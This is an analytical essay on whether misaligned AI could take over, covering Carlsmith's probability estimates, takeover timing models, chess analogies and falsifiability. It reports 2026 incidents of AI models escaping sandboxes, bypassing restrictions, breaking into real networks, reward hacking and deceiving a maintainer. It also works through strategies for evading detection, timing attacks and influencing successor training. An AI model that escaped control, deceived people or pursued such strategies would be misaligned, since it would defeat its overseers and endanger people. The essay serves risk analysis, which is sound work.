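AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) implies that leading models can break into a well-secured company network without human help, at least in a simulation. The models had their safeguards off and got some extra access from a setup error. They also faced no active defenders, whereas a real intruder would face people trying to stop it.

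### The warnings of 2026

Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones, and worse at judging when somebody will catch them. Carlsmith therefore expects people to see misaligned AIs seek power in minor ways before any does so on a large scale. He calls these incidents "warning shots" and would like them to come early, while they are easy to contain and researchers have time to learn from them.

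Several incidents came before the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reports that in April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped from a sealed test environment after researchers told it to try, and had found a way to email one of them. In May OpenAI said that one of its internal models had bypassed its restrictions and posted test results to the code-sharing site GitHub instead of an internal channel.

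OpenAI also had more direct warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on duty decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later wrote that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its monitoring had worked, but the people who saw the results did not think them serious enough to stop the test.

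The breach itself had more effect. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described monitoring that covers everything a model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment check that can block a model from internal use.

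AISI reacted faster to its own incident that month, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that after detecting the activity, the institute ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved. Later the same day, it disabled all access to the models. AISI says it exists to uncover precisely this kind of model behaviour. It also ran the tests itself, so it lost little by stopping them. A company that relied on the same model for its daily work would have found the decision much harder.

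Carlsmith thinks a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans that seem out of the question in calmer times. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

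### Why warnings may not be enough

People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, Carlsmith says that penalising an AI for lying during training may only teach it not to tell lies that get caught. According to Axios, OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

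Warnings could also become rarer as AI becomes more capable, even if its goals do not improve. A more capable system can better predict what testers want to see and which attempts they would detect. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model always passes a test. If a misaligned model fails 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 17 per cent. If a more strategic misaligned model fails only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 47 per cent. After a run of clean tests, people might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems.

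As in Carlsmith's story of the chimpanzees, some people would probably carry on despite the danger, and competition would push others to follow. If safety measures made AI slower or less useful, anyone using well-behaved AI against badly behaved AI would also be at a disadvantage.

Rapid progress also leaves less time to act on a warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to design, build and secure its hardest network, and that the institute's chief executive had expected the network to last much longer.

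An AI could also cause a disaster without anyone knowing it was responsible. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says there could be an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that people blame on whoever was using the system. Many customers have agreements under which the AI company deletes records of their conversations, so investigators might have nothing to examine. He suggests compromises between privacy and safety, such as keeping the records securely for a limited time. In the Hugging Face case, investigators did trace the intrusion to OpenAI's models, but those models were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

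### Keeping a large project secret

Large research and manufacturing projects are hard to hide, so Carlsmith treats the need for secrecy as one of the main constraints on an AI's rise. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes capabilities an actor can reveal and still use, such as a state's nuclear weapons, from those that are useful only while secret. A state can often get its way by threatening to use a weapon, but an AI with few resources could not, because revealing what it had would let people take it away.

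Secrecy becomes harder to keep over time, as it does with more workers. If people have a probability d of detecting and stopping the AI each month, its chance of lasting n months is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

Slow growth is easier to achieve, but it gives the AI much more time to get caught. In the earlier example, turning $1,000 into $1 million took about 10 months if the AI's money doubled every month, and about 72 months if it grew by 10 per cent a month. If the AI had a 5 per cent chance of being corrected each month, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 months, but only about a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting 72.

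Even so, if 1,000 AIs tried the slow route independently, about 25 would evade correction. The fourth premise holds if even one does, so people would have to stop them all. But people could learn from early failed attempts. If that doubled the monthly chance of correction to 10 per cent, the expected number of survivors would fall from 25 to about 0.5.

The formula, like the risk that workers will report a project, matters less if the AI has nothing to hide. Carlsmith adds that misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open, perhaps with some human support. People might also notice the danger and still leave the AI running because the losses from switching it off would be too great.

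### One dominant AI or many

Discussions of takeover often imagine a single AI that leaves every rival far behind. Pimpale considers this less likely if AI takes months or years to become vastly superhuman, rather than hours or weeks, because several projects could then advance together. Secrets may also leak from the leader to its competitors.

Kraus thinks a superintelligence might struggle against billions of people and perhaps billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which would not want any one system to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. Kraus answers that aligning AI may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

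To see how much depends on cooperation, suppose that there are ten equally strong AI systems and that people without AI are as strong as two of them. The contest formula then gives these results:

| Situation | Strength of the attack | Strength of the opposition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI is misaligned | 1 | 11 | 8% |
| Nine are misaligned, and all the others resist whichever attacks | 1 | 11 | 8% |
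| Five are misaligned and cooperate | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| Nine are misaligned and cooperate | 9 | 3 | 75% |

In this example, nine misaligned AIs that block one another are no more likely to take over than one on its own. If the other eight stayed out of the fight, however, the attacker would face an opposition of 3 and its chance would rise to 25 per cent. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system may share information and coordinate much better than human groups, and that systems with quite different goals could still work together against humanity.

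Competing AIs can also leave people powerless even if no single AI wins. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet humans as a whole have far more power than chimpanzees. If most of the strongest AIs were misaligned and ran most of the economy, people could lose their influence while the AIs competed. Carlsmith also considers arrangements in which people share power with AIs they cannot dislodge, but he doubts these would last, since an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

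### Acting early because of a rival

Competition also affects when an AI might act. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. But waiting gives an AI's rival more time to act first, so each has an incentive to act when its overall chance of success is highest.

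Suppose an AI would have a 5 per cent chance of success if it acted now. If it could prepare undisturbed, this would rise to 15 per cent after one year, 28 per cent after two, 50 per cent after three and 60 per cent after four. Every year there is a probability r that the rival moves first and ruins its plans. If sₜ is its chance of success after t years of preparation, a plan to act at that point succeeds with probability:

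(1 − r)ᵗ × sₜ

| Yearly chance that the rival moves first | Act now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% | 28% | 50% | **60%** |
| 20% | 5% | 12% | 18% | **26%** | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | **7.5%** | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| 70% | **5%** | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The figures in bold mark the best time to act. An AI without a rival would wait four years, but one that faced a 70 per cent chance each year of losing its opportunity would act immediately, even though it would probably fail.

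If many AIs were in this position and each had a 5 per cent chance of taking over, there would be an average of 19 failures before the first success. There would be about a 60 per cent chance that the first ten attempts all failed. An AI that could safely wait until its own chance of success was 60 per cent would probably succeed at its first attempt. Competition among AIs therefore makes it more likely that failed takeovers would come before a successful one, and people could use those failures to improve their defences.

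These failures might do terrible harm. In Sotala's scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", many systems attack despite knowing they will probably lose, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such damage could also weaken the institutions that would have to deal with the next attempt. However, an AI's first hostile move might be much smaller, because it might want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

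The example assumes that an AI gains nothing by cooperating. If it could count on a peaceful future worth a tenth as much to it as a successful takeover, a 5 per cent chance of takeover would not be worth the risk. Actors with a temporary advantage also do not always use it. Pimpale notes that for several years after the Second World War only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and that everyone knew the Soviet Union would catch up. Some senior officers wanted to attack first, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea because of the number of people who would die, a concern an AI might not share.

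### Would a takeover be easy or hard?

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky takes a position between the two answers. He guesses that many of the obstacles for AIs would come from coordinating with one another, especially across different companies. But he thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons, particularly if the AIs were far more capable than people.

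He suggests that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing hostile. If it were always helpful and honest, people would keep giving it more authority and improving its abilities, and those worried about its goals would have little evidence for their concerns. A spectacular attack could be one of its worst moves, because people would become angry and use AI less, even if they did not shut it down.

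If the AI waits, a newer model with different goals may replace it. Replacement has the same effect as the rival in the table, even when no other AI is seeking power. When developers release new models every few months, a misaligned AI has less time to wait and may have to act while it is still weak. It might instead try to influence how its successors are trained, which Karnofsky thinks people should guard against most carefully.

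Karnofsky is fairly hopeful about the period when AI is roughly as capable as people. If people can make takeover very difficult at that stage, even a few months could yield millions of person-years of AI work, some of it on making later systems safer. Responsible companies could also use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. He puts the chance that things go well at about 50 per cent even if people remain reckless. He works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, so he has a large financial stake in one of the companies he discusses.

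Kraus thinks even a superhuman AI might fail, because intelligence is not the same as power. Sable overcomes a series of obstacles, and at each one, people could have stopped it with better security or more attention to warning signs. Kraus also thinks cheap, fast language models could monitor more capable systems for signs of hostile plans, and shares other critics' doubts about how quickly AI could develop new weapons.

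Kraus considers it unrealistic that nobody in the story suspects an AI is behind Sable's attacks. Events in 2026 partly support this criticism, since Hugging Face noticed an AI intruder and the public soon learned where it had come from. But OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, much as Sable's makers ignored warning signs. Kraus thinks it is too early for sceptics to claim they have been proved right, and that even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

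### From AI power to human disempowerment

Even if opposition failed, people might keep much of their own power. Domination by one party always means a loss of power for another, but AIs could gain power-to, the kind of power that would help them achieve their goals, without people losing theirs. The argument Bales examines, that powerful AI must mean powerless people, therefore depends on switching between these two meanings of "power".

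Bales identifies two better arguments. An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Or it might take so much money, land or energy that people had too little left. Whether it would do either depends heavily on how ambitious its goals are. A system that only has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for controlling civilisation, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

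The argument from labour and interference also requires the AI's abilities to fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". The AI would have to be strong enough to control people, but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. A much stronger AI might have no reason to control anyone, although it could still take resources that people need. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists. If abilities improve gradually, AIs would probably pass through it at some point.

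Within that zone, as in Potapov's account, an AI might prefer trade to force. People could respond to an attack by trying to shut the AI down using whatever systems they still controlled, or by allying with some AIs against others. But research on human nations suggests that while trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many others can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one partner. Bales infers that trade might pacify an AI most effectively if it were the only advanced one, so trade might protect people less in a world of many AIs.

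People might also keep a flourishing society on Earth while AIs controlled the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might allow this because they respected human wishes a little, or because they feared retaliation if people had sufficiently destructive weapons. Bales counts this outcome as disenfranchisement, though he accepts that some would not call it disempowerment.

These conditions are why Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. The case is notably weaker without assuming that the AI has very ambitious goals and abilities far beyond those of people, and he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. An AI would need far less ambition and ability to become rich or run a large company, so evidence that it could do either would not show that it could disempower humanity.

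## Why the route is hard to predict, and whether that weakens the argument

An AI that sought power might earn money, hire workers, win people's trust or wait for them to give it authority. Nobody can say which it would try, and it might find a route that nobody has described. Sceptics see this as a weakness in the argument, because a claim without details is hard to check. Defenders reply that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that will lead to it.

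### Knowing the result without the moves

Anyone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than the best human players, can expect to lose but can't predict which moves will beat them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be similar, in that people could not know which strategy or technology it would use but could be confident that it would win.

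The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge stressed that people can foresee little of what a greater mind will do. Early in his career, he proposed a story about a hero with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know exactly what it would do. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge applied the point to history, arguing that the usual ways of predicting the future would fail once superhuman intelligence existed.

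Yudkowsky thinks we can still predict some outcomes without knowing the route. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows where the friend is going and trusts the friend to find the way. He also imagines a forecaster who gives accurate probabilities for each of the chess champion Garry Kasparov's possible moves, and a second player who picks moves at random using those probabilities. Kasparov would easily beat this player, even though the forecaster could predict both players' next moves equally well. The forecaster can expect Kasparov to win because of what the forecaster knows about his aim and ability.

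Vinge's point can also count against Yudkowsky's. If people cannot foresee what a greater mind would do, they may not be able to foresee the result either. Yudkowsky's method works only if people know what the mind wants and how hard that would be to get, given its ability.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "easy calls" and "hard calls" about the future. They consider it an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and a hard call how it would do so. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples of the distinction. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but the ice will certainly melt. *Book Review*, a largely favourable discussion of their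 book, quotes another example from the history of technology. It is fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something the laws of physics allow, and much harder to predict when.

Predictions that seem easy can still be wrong. Quirk notes that Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović in their own book. She was a flight attendant whose plane broke up at about 10,000 metres in 1972. Anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares offer her case as a reason for hope.

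The examples also differ in why they are easy to predict. The lottery and the ice cube are predictable because almost every possible draw leaves the ticket worthless and almost every arrangement of the molecules is liquid. Stockfish wins because it searches for sequences of legal moves that lead to its victory, which need not be common. An AI's rise to power would be like chess in this respect, so its success is easy to predict only if there is good evidence that the AI is much more able than whoever opposes it.

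segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, makes a related objection to the counting arguments in the book. An algorithm's possible outputs are not equally likely, so the number of bad ones reveals little about what it will do. A phone's autocorrect has a vast number of possible replacements for a misspelt word, and still works far better than chance.

### How far the chess analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules, both players start with the same pieces, and there are records of millions of games. An AI that began without power would have none of these advantages, and neither would anyone trying to predict whether it would succeed.

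The records are what make predictions about chess so reliable. Players have ratings based on their past results, and the standard Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings, D, into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own chance of beating Stockfish at one in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 2,450 points. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of only 64 per cent. The chess analogy therefore supports near-certainty that a superintelligence would win, but much less confidence in an AGI that is only slightly better than the best people, and nobody has a rating for an AI playing against a society. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would win, but they rely on its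 speed and ability to copy itself, which is closer to Karnofsky's argument from numbers.

A powerless AI would also start at a large disadvantage, like a chess player missing most of its pieces. Titotal's main question is therefore more relevant than an ordinary game: how many pieces must the chess program Stockfish give up before an average player can beat it? Readers who discussed the experiment in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reported mixed results. One fairly strong amateur beat Stockfish on the first attempt when it started without a rook, but lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds, a version of another chess program that starts without its queen, which is worth much more than a rook.

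Part of the explanation may be that Stockfish looks for the best moves against a perfect opponent. When it is far behind, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for choosing between them. A program can do better by steering towards positions that real people handle badly. Skill can therefore make up for a large initial disadvantage if it includes a good understanding of the opponent's weaknesses. An AI trained on human writing might have some of that understanding. But it could not rehearse its rise against a real society, whereas a chess program can practise without its queen as often as its developers like.

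People can also change the rules. They can switch off an AI that is winning, pass a law against what it is doing, or use equally strong AI systems themselves. But an AI might make a good deal of progress before anyone realised they were in a contest, whereas both players in a chess game know it has started.

These differences make the result much less certain than that of a game against Stockfish, though they do not show that the AI would lose. Kraus, writing in Lawfare, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled and perhaps cannot settle: how hard it is to align AI, what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

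### Danger without a known route

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept that it is very hard to predict how superhuman AGIs would pursue power. They still consider deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk, even if nobody can identify a specific route. They expect highly intelligent agents to be very good at achieving their goals. They also expect conflict, because some kinds of power, such as military power, come at others' expense and because people would use their own power to disable a misaligned AI.

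This is a claim about what people should risk, so it does not require takeover to be likely. Many people would refuse to accept a one per cent chance of losing civilisation. But the argument needs some reason to think the chance is not far smaller. Otherwise, ignorance of the route could be used to forbid almost any new technology. Software companies assume that their programs contain unknown security flaws because earlier programs nearly always did. There is no comparable record of powerless AIs gaining control of societies, so the argument depends heavily on how much intelligence helps in gaining power.

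Ngo and colleagues sketch two routes to make the danger easier to picture. In one, people delegate more and more decisions to AI assistants, which manipulate their users and come to control large organisations. In the other, AGIs design new weapons and gain access to the facilities that could make them. Many researchers worry more about the first, more gradual route, which could involve millions or billions of copies of AGIs. Ngo and colleagues concede in their conclusion that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal.

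### Any of these, or all of these?

How likely an AI takeover seems can depend on whether a writer lists alternative routes to power or the steps that a single route requires. If an AI has four independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, which is much higher than the chance for any one route. If a single route has six independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, even though each step is likely to succeed.

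The steps and routes in real arguments are rarely independent. Suppose all four routes can work only if companies monitor their AI systems badly. If there is a 25 per cent chance of bad monitoring, and each route then has a separate 40 per cent chance of working, each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls from about 34 per cent for independent routes to about 22 per cent, because good monitoring would stop them all.

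Shared causes raise the chance that every step in a chain succeeds. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is exceptionally capable. If it is, each of the six steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, and otherwise each has a 45 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all six succeed is about 37 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the steps were independent. The chance is higher because an AI that has passed the first few steps is probably exceptionally capable, and so more likely to pass the rest.

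| | Independent | Partly shared cause | Always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four routes, 10% each | 34% | 22% | 10% |
| All six steps, 70% each | 12% | 37% | 70% |

Real routes also consist of several steps, some of which are shared. If an AI had four independent routes, each with six steps that had a 70 per cent chance of success, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of completing at least one route. If three of the six steps were the same for every route, such as finding hardware to run on and avoiding correction, the chance would fall to about 28 per cent.

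Money, workers, trust and delegated authority may not be four separate routes. An AI might need money to pay workers and a trusting owner to hold the money, which would make them steps in a single plan. It might also be able to substitute one for another, as when an admirer works for free. Any calculation has to start by deciding which of these relationships holds, and the evidence does not yet settle that.

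### Carlsmith's chain of estimates

Carlsmith gives one of the best-known calculations of this kind. His report sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands the value of power, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% |
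| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than misaligned ones that people would still be tempted to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% |
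| **All six** | **about 5%** |

The figures can be multiplied even though the premises are related, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The fifth premise is the closest to the question of whether an AI could gain decisive power. Its estimate is conditional on misaligned systems having already done enormous damage, and even then Carlsmith thinks humanity would more likely than not avoid being disempowered.

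In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes can produce such an increase because the individual estimates are multiplied together. Raising each of the first five by 6 to 12 percentage points would double the result.

The first two premises also look stronger than they did in 2021, since companies now compete to sell agents that plan over many steps, and some models have broken into simulated company networks that nobody was actively defending. Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other four figures gives about 10 per cent. The third figure might need to rise as well. Carlsmith set it as low as 40 per cent partly because researchers could make a lot of progress on alignment in 50 years, and they will have much less time if such systems arrive decades before 2070.

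Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into many premises can make its conclusion seem too unlikely. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the final probability. Three extra premises at 99 per cent each would reduce it by only about 3 per cent, but a cautious person who gave each of them 90 per cent would reduce it by about 27 per cent. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit his premises.

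A short chain can also mislead, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He thinks this is only a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

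Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts modern estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before they were six, and anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Carlsmith has no such records. He asks readers to hold his numbers very lightly, but prefers them to a phrase like "significant risk", which people can interpret in many ways. Readers can also use the numbers to find where they disagree. A critic who puts the fifth premise at 5 per cent instead of 40 doubts that AI could overcome human opposition, but may still agree with Carlsmith about how companies will train it.

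### What detailed scenarios can establish

Some writers describe one possible future in detail instead of estimating probabilities. *AI 2027* follows a fictional AI company as it automates its own research, and the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable. *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to the book, says that the Sable story is not a prediction. Each choice in the story may seem plausible, but the whole path soon becomes very unlikely as the choices accumulate. A story with 12 independent choices, each 80 per cent likely to be right, has about a 7 per cent chance of being right throughout.

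Extra detail can nevertheless make a story more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

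*Book Review* warns of the reverse mistake, in which a reader may find one part of the Sable story silly and then dismiss every danger from AI. Quirk has a similar concern, and thinks the story matters little to the book's argument because the story consists of details that are hard to predict. To guard against such dismissals, Yudkowsky and Soares often describe the AI trying several tactics, and they say that it does not matter which one works. They also make some of Sable's tasks harder than they expect them to be in reality.

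This technique deals with uncertainty about individual tactics, but not with assumptions that affect the whole story. *Book Review* identifies three such assumptions, which it calls "hard steps": Sable's copies work together towards one goal, Sable gains a substantial lead over other AI systems, and people do not discover it in time to organise a response. Trying ten tactics instead of one would not help an AI much if its copies disagreed or a rival of equal ability opposed it.

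Scenarios are probably most useful for identifying such assumptions. A coherent story can also show that a route exists, provided that each step is possible, but it cannot show that the outcome is likely. Several stories may be little more informative than one if they share assumptions. In both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, AI comes to reason in an internal language that people cannot read, and its developers accept this because it is more efficient. If developers kept the reasoning readable, both stories might fail at the same point.

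A scenario with dates is easier to check than one without. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, for example, gives a figure for ownerless AI copies in November 2026, which readers can compare with what happens. A missed date does not refute the general argument, because the same events could still happen later. But if many dates passed without the expected events, readers would have reason to trust the scenario less.

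### Can anyone show that the claim is false?

Matthew Barnett, who had disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, also criticised Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. They write that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and is not. They reject its comparison between AI training and evolution because developers can adjust a model much more finely than natural selection adjusts a species. They think the misbehaviour of current models looks more like ordinary human failings than alien drives. They also point out that developers have so far improved safety from one model to the next by finding problems and fixing them. The three have a stake in the dispute, because critics have told them that their company's work will destroy the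 world.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that AI will take over may not be falsifiable, because believers can reconcile it with any behavior by an AI. They can call bad behavior a warning and say that a well-behaved AI is waiting for a better opportunity.

Probability theory forbids using both observations as support. If H is the claim that an AI is dangerous and E is the observation that it behaves badly, then:

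P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability of H before the observation is a weighted average of its probabilities afterwards. If bad behaviour would raise it, good behaviour must lower it. The reduction may be very small if a dangerous AI would be good at hiding, but anyone who becomes more worried whatever the AI does is making a mistake.

One reply is that a theory can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. Suppose a dog is trapped in a burning house, and someone predicts that the fire will spread and kill it. As the fire spreads, it supports this prediction over the theory that the fire will soon go out. But it doesn't help decide between this prediction and the theory that the fire will spread but the dog will survive, because the two agree until the end. Similarly, the view that AI will become extremely capable but stay harmless agrees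 with Yudkowsky and Soares's view until the end, so it is just as hard to test in advance.

Critics answer that the two sides are still not equal, because a theory that predicts danger at some unspecified later time is compatible with almost everything that happens before then. A better reply is that a claim can be hard to check and still be true. Such a claim deserves suspicion when someone is nearly certain of it, so the charge weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's "easy call" more than Carlsmith's 10 per cent. A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to accepting only empirical evidence, since theoretical arguments can also give good reasons for belief. They can, but theoretical reasoning about a new technology has a poor record unless somebody can test parts of it along the way.

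A long period without a disaster is also weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasters who predict no change do well until a rare catastrophe happens. He imagines a world with a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. If that chance is annual, the average wait for one would be 50 years.

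A common scoring method squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and adds up the results, so a lower total is better. After 49 years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 2 per cent every year would have a total of about 0.02, and one who said zero would have a perfect score. If the catastrophe came in year 50, the totals would be 0.98 and 1. The forecaster who was right about the risk would be behind for 49 years and then slightly ahead, and nobody could compare the scores if the catastrophe had killed everyone.

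### Evidence on the separate abilities

Researchers cannot safely test whether an AI could take over the world, but they can test many of the abilities it would need. Uuk and colleagues reviewed eight such properties, including persuasion, that other researchers had linked to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each of the 19 studies measured what it intended to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

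The results are below, along with the verdicts the reviewers would have reached under stricter and more lenient scoring. Some studies count more than once because they tested several properties.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
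| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score behaviour) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
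| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control overall as "weakly plausible". This again describes the quality of the evidence, and they do not combine the eight verdicts into a probability. The threat models they drew on treat the properties as necessary, but nobody has shown that together they would be enough, or how they affect each other. The same difficulty makes it unclear whether to treat an AI's possible sources of power as alternatives or as steps.

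The reviewers rate replication "speculative" because the two studies they found conflict. One reported that models could copy themselves, while the RepliBench study found that models fell short of what they would need to do so. The reviewers found more studies of strategic deception, but most of these prompted or strongly steered the models towards deceiving, so it is unclear how often models would deceive unprompted. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Even so, they gave no property a strong positive verdict.

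The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, and later tests have changed the assessment of at least two properties. Palisade Research's 2026 experiment provides much stronger evidence of the technical skills that replication requires, although the AI did not have to earn money or evade a real company's defences. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a software maintainer is a single episode, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. But the model did this on the open internet without being told to, which partly answers the objection that deception appears only in artificial experiments.

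Some of the missing evidence may never become available, because researchers would have to let an AI try to escape and survive to show convincingly that it could. Uuk and colleagues accept that responsible researchers will not run the most dangerous tests under realistic conditions. They also exclude passive loss of control, in which people voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI, so their conclusions do not apply to AI that gains power in this way.
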